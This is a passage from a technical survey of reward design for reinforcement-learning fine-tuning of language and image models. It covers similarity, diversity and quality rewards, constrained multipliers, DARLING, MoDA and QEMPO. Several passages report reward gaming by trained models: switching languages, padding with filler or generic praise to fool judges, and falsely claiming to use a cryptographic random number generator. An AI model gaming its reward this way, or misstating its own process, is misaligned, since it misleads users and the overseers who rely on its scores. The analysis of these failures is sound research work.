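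The first stage also has no rule against copying the source, because the ranking compares paraphrases only with each other. A near copy could rank as the most distinctive in its group. The second stage addresses this by adding 1 point if the other model's answer is partly wrong and 2 if it is wholly wrong, and by giving zero to any paraphrase that the model answers correctly. The other model always gives the same answer to the same question, so an exact copy of a question it got right earns nothing.

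Yu and colleagues measured the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Paraphrasing model | Same meaning | Mean diversity | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 64.7% | 0.900 | 58.2% |
| After the first stage | 80.4% | 0.865 | 69.5% |
| After both stages | 87.5% | 0.931 | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 98.7% | 0.480 | 47.3% |
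| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted only | 96.0% | 0.892 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted only | 96.4% | 0.880 | 84.9% |

The first stage improved meaning preservation by about 16 percentage points, but diversity fell slightly despite the diversity reward. Diversity rose only in the second stage, when copies no longer received any reward. This fits the idea that the ranking only weakly discouraged copying, but Yu and colleagues did not test the gate and the ranking separately. Two larger models still had a higher product of meaning preservation and diversity without any training. Qwen3-8B's paraphrases nearly always kept the meaning but were often close to copies, so a high similarity score alone is a poor target.

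In both training and evaluation, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether paraphrases preserved meaning, so the trained model could have learned to exploit its errors. Two other language models put the final rate of meaning preservation at 84% and 86%, and human annotators, who checked 500 paraphrases of 100 questions, put it at 83%. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore somewhat lenient, but not enough to explain the improvement.

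The reward has no fluency term, and the prompt lists double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as ways to make a question harder. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on the paraphrased questions rose from 30% with the untrained paraphraser to 46% with the fully trained one. The project aimed for this increase, but an ordinary paraphrasing tool would also need a reward for readability.

### When more overlap with a reference makes replies worse

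When a system rewords a text, the similarity reward compares its output with that text. Dialogue is harder because the reference is just one of many possible replies. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures word overlap, including synonyms, between the generated reply and the real one. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both replies the same intent, such as informing or asking a question.

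To find the point at which pursuing each reward stops helping, the researchers first trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and periodically measured the replies with a separate evaluation score. As the reward rose, the evaluation score went up and then down. They call the reward value at the peak the proxy point.

The value of one reward at which the evaluation score peaks depends on the other reward. Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the evaluation score against both rewards together, fitted a smooth surface to the data and took its highest point. This joint peak fell at different reward values from the peaks found by plotting the score against each reward separately. Models trained to reach the joint peak scored higher than models trained to reach the separate ones. The peaks differ because the two rewards are correlated, so training for one also changes the other.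 A fixed limit on overlap may therefore need to change when a designer adds another reward term or changes its weight.

Half of the evaluation score consists of BLEU, ROUGE and a variant of BLEU, which measure overlap with the reference reply. The other half measures variety and length, through distinct three-word phrases, vocabulary size and the longest output. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures so that over-optimisation would appear, and did not intend them to model human preferences. A decline in the score might mean only that replies had become more alike.

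Rewarding overlap with a reference can easily teach a policy to give stock replies. Suppose a conversation has ten equally likely replies of five words each. A reply that reproduces one of them and shares one word with each of the others averages 0.28 overlap with the ten. A stock reply that shares two words with each averages 0.40, even though it matches none of them exactly. A policy rewarded for overlap with one randomly chosen reply per conversation would therefore learn the stock reply.

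#### Multipliers in place of fixed weights

Moskovitz and colleagues then replaced the fixed weights with weights that depend on how far each reward is from its proxy point. In the best version, which they call ξ-PPO, the main objective is to stay close to the starting model. The two rewards are constraints, with targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Each constraint has a multiplier ξ, which rises while its reward is below the target and falls while it is above. The PPO update uses the combined advantage

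A = (2 − w_1 − w_2)·A_KL + w_1·A_METEOR + w_2·A_intent, with w_i = tanh(ξ_i).

The tanh function keeps each weight between −1 and 1. For example, METEOR might be below its target and have a weight of 0.8, while intent is above its target and has a weight of −0.3. The update then raises METEOR, lowers the intent score and gives closeness to the starting model a weight of 1.5. Fixed positive weights cannot push a reward down this way.

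ξ-PPO reached a higher evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights when both had the same number of preliminary tuning runs. It also held up better when training ran three times as long, which makes sense because designers tune fixed weights for a particular training length. Setting the targets 10% too low sped up progress but lowered the final score, while setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards past the useful range. A variant that maximised the rewards while keeping them below their targets did worse, probably because its multipliers oscillated.

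With the constraint that failed on Li, Woo and colleagues' mathematics problems, only the correctness reward was left when the weight fell, and the model's guesses rarely earned it. A falling weight in ξ-PPO instead strengthens the pull towards the starting model, which applies to every token whether or not the reply is good.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and METEOR is a crude reward. The method also requires a reliable evaluation score to find the targets, and anyone with such a score could instead use it to stop training early or choose fixed weights. Later work still uses the idea as a baseline. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it to a single learned reward model.

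### Correctness, coverage and language in image captions

Modern similarity rewards often compare facts instead of words. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models to write detailed image captions. A language model splits each caption into short factual claims and computes three rewards:

- Correctness is the share of the caption's claims that are true and "pointable", meaning that a person could point to the thing in the image.
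- Coverage is the share of the claims in a reference caption that the new caption also makes or implies.
- Language quality is the average of scores for clarity, fluency and coherence.

Ye and colleagues used a GRPO variant that standardises each reward separately, with eight captions per image and no KL penalty. They gave a caption the language reward only if it was between half and twice as long as the reference.

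An ablation study removed one component at a time, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model and equal reward weights. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well another model can answer questions from the caption alone, and CapArena compares captions in pairs. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
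| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without correctness | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without coverage | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the pointable rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Rewards summed before standardisation | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Older reference captions | 46.8 | 73.6 | −17.3 | 152 |

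Removing the language reward improved both measures of content, DCScore and CaptionQA. But the captions became nearly three times as long as the original model's, and their CapArena score fell below where it had started.

Padding of this kind can raise the reward because extra claims never lower coverage. Suppose the reference contains ten claims, and a caption makes eight true claims that cover five of them. The model then adds ten guesses, of which four are true and two match the reference. Correctness falls from 1.00 to 0.67, while coverage rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The main version of BalCapRL uses nominal weights of 0.1 on correctness and 0.3 on coverage. A plain weighted sum would rise by 0.03 with those weights but fall with equal ones. Standardising each reward separately would change these numbers.

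When Ye and colleagues removed the length gate, captions shrank to an average length of 81, because a model can avoid mistakes by making fewer claims. A lower limit of half the reference's length helped, but an upper limit alone didn't. Raising the upper limit from two to three times the reference's length increased DCScore from 52.0 to 54.0 but lowered CapArena from −19.0 to −62.7. The ablation table lists a CapArena score of −12.0 for what appears to be the same two-times setting, so differences of about 7 points, including the apparent loss from removing coverage, may be noise.

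The pointable rule prevents stock phrasing. Without it, the model described a picture of three stone blocks as "a serene and contemplative scene" and praised the arrangement's balance and harmony. The judge accepted these remarks as correct because they suit almost any picture and are hard to disprove. They also read smoothly, which earned the language reward. A correctness check can therefore encourage empty text unless it also tests whether each claim is specific.

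Including a correctness reward mattered more than its exact weight. With the other two weights fixed at 0.3, raising the correctness weight from 0 to 0.1 improved DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8. Further increases, up to 0.4, left DCScore between 52.0 and 52.8, while CapArena fell from −3.8 to about −10.

### Good answers that the reference lacks

A similarity term can also penalise a good answer for differing from the reference. If someone asks "Are you coming tonight?" and the reference reply is "Yes, I'll be there at eight", then "Who else is going?" is a natural response. But it shares no words with the reference and has a different intent, so it would score zero on both terms of the reward that Moskovitz and colleagues used.

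Garg and colleagues found the same problem in customer support. Their model scored 0.632 on similarity to the agent's reply when given only the conversation, and 0.821 when given only keywords from that reply. They attribute the lower score to conversations with several valid replies, where the right one depends on information outside the chat. More training on similarity can't supply that information, so it can only teach the model to produce the most common reply.

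Splitting texts into claims reduces the penalty for different wording, but the reward still depends on what the reference includes. When Ye and colleagues replaced their reference captions with older ones from a weaker model, DCScore fell to 46.8, below the 51.8 they got without a coverage reward. They conclude that a weak reference may be worse than none. But the comparison doesn't isolate the coverage reward, because the length limits also depend on the reference and the judge uses it to help decide which claims are true.

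The training prompt lets the judge check a claim against either the image or the reference caption, so a correct detail can look like an error if the reference omits it. When Ye and colleagues later turned their reward into an evaluation metric, they told the judge not to reject a claim only because it was missing from the reference. They also relaxed the pointable rule to accept inferences with visible support, such as recognising a bride from her dress and veil. The training reward had no such allowance, and they acknowledge that it may undervalue captions with reasonable inferences.

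## Text experiments that reward quality and diversity together

Tasks such as brainstorming and storytelling have no reference text to match, so designers often reward quality alone, which tends to make a model's answers more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured this loss of diversity under PPO. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a copy on a learned preference score with β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model.

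PPO greatly reduced the variety of wording and embeddings among summaries of the same post, but it hardly changed a measure of logical variety that counts contradictions between sentences. It also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. The preference score alone doesn't explain this smaller loss of variety, because when Kirk and colleagues used the score only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation model, summaries of different posts stayed at least about as varied as before.

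The loss of variety came with a gain in quality. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries to the imitation model's on both Reddit posts and news articles. Raising β lowered quality, as expected, but also made summaries of the same post even more alike. At the optimum, a larger β should move the policy back toward the more varied imitation model, so these runs may have ended far from the optimum.

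Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of diversity in models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found such a loss using a meaning-based measure in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 real user prompts, with a learned preference score as the only reward. The average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which gave less varied answers before training, it fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

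### DARLING: quality multiplied by diversity

Li and colleagues' remedy is DARLING (diversity-aware reinforcement learning), a variant of GRPO. It samples eight answers to a prompt and scores each one with the preference model. It also uses a classifier to group answers that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group.

In one of their examples, two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", and the other two jokes are different. Each pun joke differs from two of the three other answers, so it scores 2/3. The remaining jokes each score 1. DARLING then calculates

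R_i = Q_i × D_i and A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G),

where D is the diversity score on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike standard GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 78% of 100 test pairs, a higher rate than general-purpose models such as GPT-4o achieved. NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on the same human labels, so the benchmark isn't fully independent of the training reward.

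The table combines Li and colleagues' tests on the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often GPT-4o prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline model's. AlpacaEval adjusts for answer length, and the Arena-Hard column covers creative writing.

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
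| Quality | Yes | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| Quality | No | 2.28 | 52.6% | 68.1% |
| Quality × four-word novelty | Yes | 2.79 | 48.5% | 65.3% |
| Quality × four-word novelty | No | 3.59 | 53.8% | 71.9% |
| Quality × meaning-based diversity | Yes | 3.35 | 51.6% | 69.7% |
| Quality × meaning-based diversity (DARLING) | No | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

DARLING restored the lost diversity and beat ordinary GRPO on quality. But more than half of its AlpacaEval gain over GRPO comes from dropping the standard deviation, a change unrelated to diversity. Against GRPO with the same change, DARLING leads by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and by 0.7 on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error is about 3 points. Its lead in distinct answers remains large.

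Dropping the division also increased diversity, but much more with DARLING's reward, where the count rose from 3.35 to 5.49, than with quality alone, where it rose from 2.08 to 2.28. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the preference scores, which the division magnifies. Their mathematics experiments are consistent with this explanation. The quality score in those experiments was a reliable 1 or 0, and dropping the division changed single-attempt accuracy only from 23.4% to 23.5%.

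DARLING was also tested in mathematics, with a classifier that judged whether two solutions used the same method. Compared with GRPO, it raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 1.9 for Qwen3-14B. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Li and colleagues also tried standardising the two scores and adding them. The sum gave 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for the product. It scored 53.2% on AlpacaEval, 2 points below the product, and 69.2% on Arena-Hard, slightly above it. These differences are small, and Li and colleagues chose multiplication mainly because it needs no mixing weights or correction for mismatched scales.

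When quality is multiplied by diversity, their relative weight still depends on where the quality score has its zero. Suppose one answer has quality 2 and diversity 0.5, and another has quality 1 and diversity 1. Both products are 1. If the preference model's zero were ten points lower, the qualities would be 12 and 11 and the products 6 and 11, so the more diverse answer would get the higher reward. The arbitrary choice of zero therefore changes what the policy learns, as it does in the method that divides rewards by an outcome's probability.

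Negative scores cause a different problem when quality is multiplied by diversity. An answer with quality −2 gets a reward of −0.5 if its diversity is 0.25 and −2 if its diversity is 1, so the policy would be penalized less for a bad answer when other answers repeat it. Preference scores can be negative, so a designer needs to shift them before multiplying, and the size of the shift sets the balance between quality and diversity.

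Multiplying quality by diversity can favour a wrong answer when a question has only one right answer. Suppose seven of eight answers are right and equivalent, each with a preference score of 2, and the eighth is wrong, with a score of 0.5. Each right answer differs from only one of the seven others, so its reward is 2 × 1/7, or about 0.29. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so its reward is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, and the update favours it. A correctness check would avoid this by giving the wrong answer zero, which may be why DARLING worked well in mathematics.

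The GRPO baseline in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies quality by diversity and, optionally, by a third factor, distance from a fixed set of reference responses. A low value for any factor lowers the whole reward, so when distance is included, an excellent response close to one of the references receives very little.

### Diversity rewards that the model gamed

The four-word novelty score in the table is the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. On open-ended prompts, training with this score produced answers that judges liked about as much as DARLING's, but fewer of them differed in meaning. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy was 22.5% with this reward, 23.4% with GRPO and 26.9% with DARLING.

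Li and colleagues found that the model often switched language or added comments about the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave its final answer, then wrote about the tough parts, what it had learned and how it would rate the question's difficulty. These changes produce new word sequences without a new solution.

Meaning-based diversity may also reward padding. In one example, the user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said they didn't need the reasoning. Before DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon four times. Afterward it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but every answer included a long justification. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. If a classifier also labels such answers as distinct, a model can raise its diversity score by repeating a suggestion with a new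 explanation.

Another prompt asked for a number between 1 and 100. The untrained model picked 53 every time, and the trained one picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of the trained model's four answers also attributed the number to a cryptographically strong random number generator, which the model almost certainly didn't use.

Some designers have limited what the diversity term can measure or how much it can count. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses a diversity reward in GRPO that compares stories by genre, style, tone and the names in them. It uses word-based and embedding measures only for evaluation, because a model can exploit them if they are part of the reward. They therefore provide a separate check on whether the stories became more varied.

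*What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits to a picture in sets of six. The model is trained using GRPO with five separately standardised rewards, and the weight on diversity adapts to how many sets fall below a minimum. The designers cap this weight because setting it too high can make the model invent unrelated objects just to make the suggestions look different. All six suggestions form one output, so the diversity score does not have to be divided among them.

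### How the group comparison can cancel diversity

With two samples per prompt, a product of quality and distance gives GRPO no signal to increase diversity. The distance d between the two answers is the same for both, so their rewards are Q_1·d and Q_2·d. After standardisation, the better answer gets an advantage of 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, whatever the value of d. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±(Q_1 − Q_2)·d/2, which still favour only the better answer.

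*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested GRPO with a quality-times-diversity reward on NoveltyBench, and the policy collapsed in every run. The paper proposes replacing GRPO with Team-GRPO, which credits each response with what it adds to the group's reward. Team-GRPO kept the answers diverse. Compared with GRPO, it also raised the value of the set, which combines quality and diversity, by 1.16 with two samples and by 0.56 with eight. The gains remained when the researchers compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

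These collapses suggest that the product alone doesn't protect diversity. The method of assigning credit also matters. The collapses don't directly contradict DARLING's success, because DARLING drops the division by the standard deviation and uses eight samples. But a designer who moves a DARLING-style reward into a standard GRPO program could lose much of its benefit.

### MoDA: numbered roles and a quality gate

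*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), which trains one model to answer differently under different role numbers. The model generates six answers to each prompt, each after an instruction such as "You are role 3". The numbers have no preset meaning, so the model has to learn how the roles should differ. Users who want one ordinary answer can leave out the instruction.

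MoDA trains with GRPO on the reward

R_i = λ_q·Q_i + λ_d·g_i·D_i + penalties,

where g_i is 1 if the answer passes a quality gate and 0 otherwise. D_i is the nearest-neighbour distance, calculated as (1 − cosine)/2 for the most similar of the other five answers. The penalties apply to answers that are too long, switch language, use the wrong format or mention their role.

The gate adapts to each prompt. Before training, the starting model writes five answers, and a preference model scores them. The threshold is

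τ = lowest score + α·(highest score − mean score).

If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer that scores 3.5 gets the full diversity reward even though the starting model averages 5. The gate therefore screens out unusually poor answers but doesn't by itself keep quality at its original average.

The quality term is μ·tanh((s − τ)/σ), where s is the answer's score, τ is the threshold and σ sets how quickly the term levels off. The term stays between −μ and μ, so an answer far above the threshold gains little from further improvement.

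The nominal weights are 1 for quality and 100 for diversity. If μ is 1, quality can change the reward by at most 2, while a change of 0.1 in cosine similarity changes the reward by 5. Among answers that pass the gate, the update will therefore often favour the more diverse ones, and maintaining quality depends far more on the gate than on the quality term.

#### What the ablations support

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of the method. The table shows average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, reading and instruction following. It also shows the diversity of ten answers to open-ended prompts from the Infinite-Chat dataset.

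| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts, no training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 | 1.90 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 | 1.82 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 | 9.77 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 | 2.33 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 | 9.64 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 | 8.75 |
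| MoDA with a single role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 | 2.57 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 | 2.69 |

Training on diversity alone produced almost the highest possible Vendi score for ten answers, but nearly all the benchmark answers were wrong when the model used its roles. The plain sum failed in the same way at weights of 10 and 100. With the gate, a weight of 100 did not cause this failure. This is strong evidence that the gate makes the weight easier to choose, as it did when designers combined correctness with brevity.

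The comparison doesn't show that a gate beats the best possible sum. At a weight of 1, the sum improved both accuracy and diversity over the starting model. No run used a weight between 1 and 10, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have come closer to MoDA's results. Finding that weight would still have taken several runs, and the drop from 68% to 5.7% suggests that a poor choice in this range can make results much worse.

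The numbered roles added less diversity than the method's name suggests. A version with only one role reached an embedding distance of 0.239, compared with 0.257 for six roles, and its accuracy was a few points lower. Handwritten personas, such as a patient educator or a skeptical analyst, reached 0.194. Most of the improvement in this table therefore seems to come from the reward.

In the main results for Qwen3-8B, MoDA has an embedding distance of 0.482 and a Vendi score of 4.40, much higher than in the ablation table. The main model trained for four passes through the data and the ablation models for two, which could explain the difference, but accuracy is 73.2% in both tables.

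#### Tests of MoDA's claims

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports that MoDA beats earlier methods on both quality and diversity. For one comparison, the researchers retrained DARLING on Qwen3-8B. With MoDA's mixture of prompts, DARLING lowered average accuracy on the general benchmarks from 62.9% to 57.9%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 84.5% to 63.5%, and instruction following from 78.4% to 53.0%.

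Four-fifths of that mixture is general instruction prompts, many of which probably have one right answer. Multiplying a preference score by diversity can favour wrong answers to such prompts, which may explain the losses. With the prompts from DARLING's original recipe, average accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.7%, so the data mixture matters as much as the formula here.

MoDA raised average accuracy to 73.2%, but about five-sixths of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 48.4% to 73.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The starting model scored 64.9% on TruthfulQA and 70.9% on HellaSwag when it could reason before answering, so MoDA may have changed how the model answers these questions more than it changed the model's knowledge. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by only 2.2 points.

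The accuracy figures also measure a different thing from the quality of the diverse answers. In the main plots, the vertical axis is benchmark accuracy without role prompts, while the horizontal axis is diversity with them. For the open-ended tasks that have their own quality scores, the results were mixed:

| Model and task | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NoveltyBench | 4.58 | 5.47 |
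| Qwen3-8B, scientific hypotheses | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, future research papers | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, NoveltyBench | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| GLM-4-9B, NoveltyBench | 4.14 | 2.70 |

The research-paper score measures similarity to the paper that scientists wrote next, so it could fall just because the model proposed other reasonable ideas. Quality fell on GLM-4-9B because the preference model gives long answers higher scores, and the policy learned to open with filler such as "As a model". When the researchers removed these openings, quality rose to about 3.3, still well below the starting model's 4.14.

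MoDA's diversity scores should be discounted similarly because training rewards distance between sentence embeddings, and two of the three diversity measures use such distances. The third is a classifier that predicts whether two answers are distinct, though it also takes sentence embeddings as input. MoDA covered 41% of the gap between the starting model and the diversity-only version on embedding distance, and 28% on the classifier's score.

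A direct count, which is better evidence, found that MoDA named 40 different shades when asked for a shade of blue 100 times, compared with 18 for the starting model. A user or program has to rotate through the roles to get this variety, because repeating the same ordinary request uses the model's standard mode.

Individual examples show both the benefit and the limits of MoDA. When asked for a well-received book, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". When asked for a reply to the chess opening 1. b3, one role suggested 2. d4, which is a move for White instead of Black.

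### QEMPO: as much entropy as a quality floor allows

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, treat quality as a requirement. Their method, QEMPO, seeks the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread probabilities, whose average quality is at least R. They define R as the average quality of the policy that maximises the usual KL-penalised reward. The solution is

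π(y) = exp(λ·Q(y)) / Z,

where λ is the multiplier for the quality floor and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This is the KL-penalised optimum without the factor π_0(y), the starting model's probability of y. Two equally good answers therefore get equal probability, even if the starting model wrote one 15 times as often as the other. The QEMPO-KL variant also limits the distance from the starting model. At its main settings, the 15 to 1 ratio would shrink to about 7 to 1.

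Removing π_0 also removes the starting model's protection against large numbers of worthless outputs. Pan and colleagues set λ to 250, so under a pass-or-fail reward each wrong text is e^250 times less likely than each right one. But a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than e^250 different 21-token texts.

#### A constraint that became a weight and a gate

The online version ran into a related problem during training. Qwen2.5-7B generated ten solutions to each math question. The update replaced PPO's clipped objective with one that combined GRPO's advantages and a penalty on the variance of the solutions' log probabilities. The penalty raises entropy by pushing the solutions toward equal probability. At first, entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues traced this to wrong solutions, where the policy could still improve the objective by becoming more random.

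Applying QEMPO's entropy term only to correct outputs made training much more stable. The sample code activates the term only when every solution in the group is correct, so this form of QEMPO is close to a quality gate.

The floor R isn't enforced in training either, because Pan and colleagues fix λ in advance. This makes λ another weight, and quality can fall below R. A constrained method would raise λ whenever average quality fell below R, much as Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted their multipliers in dialogue training.

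After this change, single-attempt accuracy was about the same as with the KL penalty. Over many attempts, the model was more likely to find at least one correct solution than with the penalty, especially on harder problems.

Most of QEMPO's evidence on open-ended text comes from offline training, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers without PPO or GRPO. Each cell in this table gives average diversity, then a quality score out of 10 from GPT-4o:

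| Model | Start | KL-penalised objective | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

QEMPO's outputs matched or slightly exceeded the quality of the usual objective's on every model and were more diverse. QEMPO-KL lost quality on both Llama models, ending below the starting model on the larger one. The diversity gains were modest and larger for wording than for meaning, as expected, because entropy counts every different text as a different answer, even when two texts express the same idea.

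### Four ways to combine the same scores

An invented example makes the differences easier to compare. Suppose a student asks for a science project, and a model gives these answers:

- **A:** Grow beans under lamps of different colours.
- **B:** Test how the colour of light affects bean plants.
- **C:** Test which shape of paper bridge holds the most weight.
- **D:** A string of random words.

A and B express the same idea. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, as in DARLING. With the gate, an answer earns a diversity reward only if its quality is at least 0.5. The last column gives the probabilities that maximize entropy while keeping average quality at 0.8 or higher, assuming these four texts are the only possible outputs.

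| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum, diversity weight 1 | Sum, diversity weight 3 | Product | Gate, diversity weight 3 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 0.60 | 2.90 | 43% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.47 | 2.80 | 0.53 | 2.80 | 31% |
| C | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 3.70 | 0.70 | 3.70 | 22% |
| D | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 3.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3% |

With a diversity weight of 1, the sum ranks the bridge project first and the random words last. Above a weight of 2.4, the random words score higher than both bean projects. The designer has to find the safe range of weights by experiment.

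The product gives the same sensible ranking without a weight. But if the preference model scored everything 2 points higher, the random words would get 2.10 and A only 1.93. The gate avoids this problem as long as its threshold moves with the scores, and D stays last at any positive weight on diversity.

The gate is sensitive to where the threshold is set. With a threshold of 0.75, the bridge project would lose its diversity reward and its total would fall to 0.70, below both bean projects. The policy would then learn to avoid the only good alternative to them. A small error in a learned quality score can also remove the diversity reward from any answer near the threshold.

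The constraint guarantees the chosen average quality if training enforces it. It still allows the random words some probability, because high scores elsewhere can offset them. It also gives the bean idea 75% of the probability, since A and B count as separate answers. Measuring entropy over ideas instead of texts would remove that bias but would require a classifier like DARLING's, with the same risk of mistakes.

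## Image experiments that reward quality and diversity together

Image generators also lose variety when designers reward quality alone. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence of this for PPO in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*. They trained the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2 with a learned aesthetic score as the reward and no diversity term. Some runs used PPO in the form of DDPO, and others used their own variant, leave-one-out PPO (LOOP), which generates K images per prompt.

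They then measured the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of images for each of four prompts (hippopotamus, octopus, snail and cheetah). PPO had the lowest diversity on all four. Raising K in LOOP increased both diversity and reward. On held-out prompts, the average aesthetic score was 6.68 with PPO, and 6.73, 7.12 and 7.71 with LOOP at K = 2, 3 and 4.

### How LOOP differs from PPO

Both methods use PPO's clipped update without a KL penalty, but they subtract different baselines from an image's reward. DDPO uses a running average of earlier rewards for the same prompt, while LOOP uses the average reward of the other K − 1 images from the same round.

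Suppose four images score 5, 6, 7 and 8, but the running average is still 5.5 because the policy has improved since the earlier rounds. DDPO's differences are −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the update makes three of the four images more likely. LOOP's are −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, so its update makes two more likely and two less. An outdated baseline therefore tends to reinforce whatever the policy already produces. Wang and colleagues found a similar drift in path planning.

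LOOP's baseline is also close to GRPO's. Excluding an image's own reward from the baseline only multiplies that reward's distance from the group mean by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of images in the group. LOOP is therefore essentially GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation.

Both methods optimize the same objective, so LOOP's higher diversity must come from how training proceeds. Gupta and colleagues didn't establish which part of LOOP is responsible. A larger K changes the baseline, but it also gives each update more images per prompt and takes longer to run. In a smaller test that changed only the baseline, LOOP's version reached a higher aesthetic score, but Gupta and colleagues reported no diversity results for that test.

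Another comparison suggests that judging images against others in their group isn't enough to increase diversity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO and GRPO. They measured diversity with DreamSim, an image embedding fitted to human judgments of similarity. When the reward was PickScore, a learned preference score, diversity was 0.397 for DDPO and 0.380 for GRPO. With HPSv2, another preference score, it was 0.427 for DDPO and 0.425 for GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation might explain why it didn't share LOOP's advantage, but neither study tested this.

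### Early rewards for sets of images

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, rewarded one specific kind of diversity. Stable Diffusion 2 tended to draw people with light skin, so they generated 16 images for each prompt and used a classifier to sort them into four skin-tone categories. The reward was

−√( Σ (share of images in category a − 1/4)² ), summed over the four categories.

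A set with four images in each category gets 0, the highest possible reward. A set with 13 images in one category and one in each of the others gets −0.65.

All 16 images receive the same reward, which would cancel under GRPO. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using clipped PPO updates and standardising rewards over the whole training batch of 128 prompts. A balanced set for one prompt could therefore score above an unbalanced set for another. The signal is noisy because every image in a balanced set is reinforced equally, whether its skin tone is common or rare in the policy's output.

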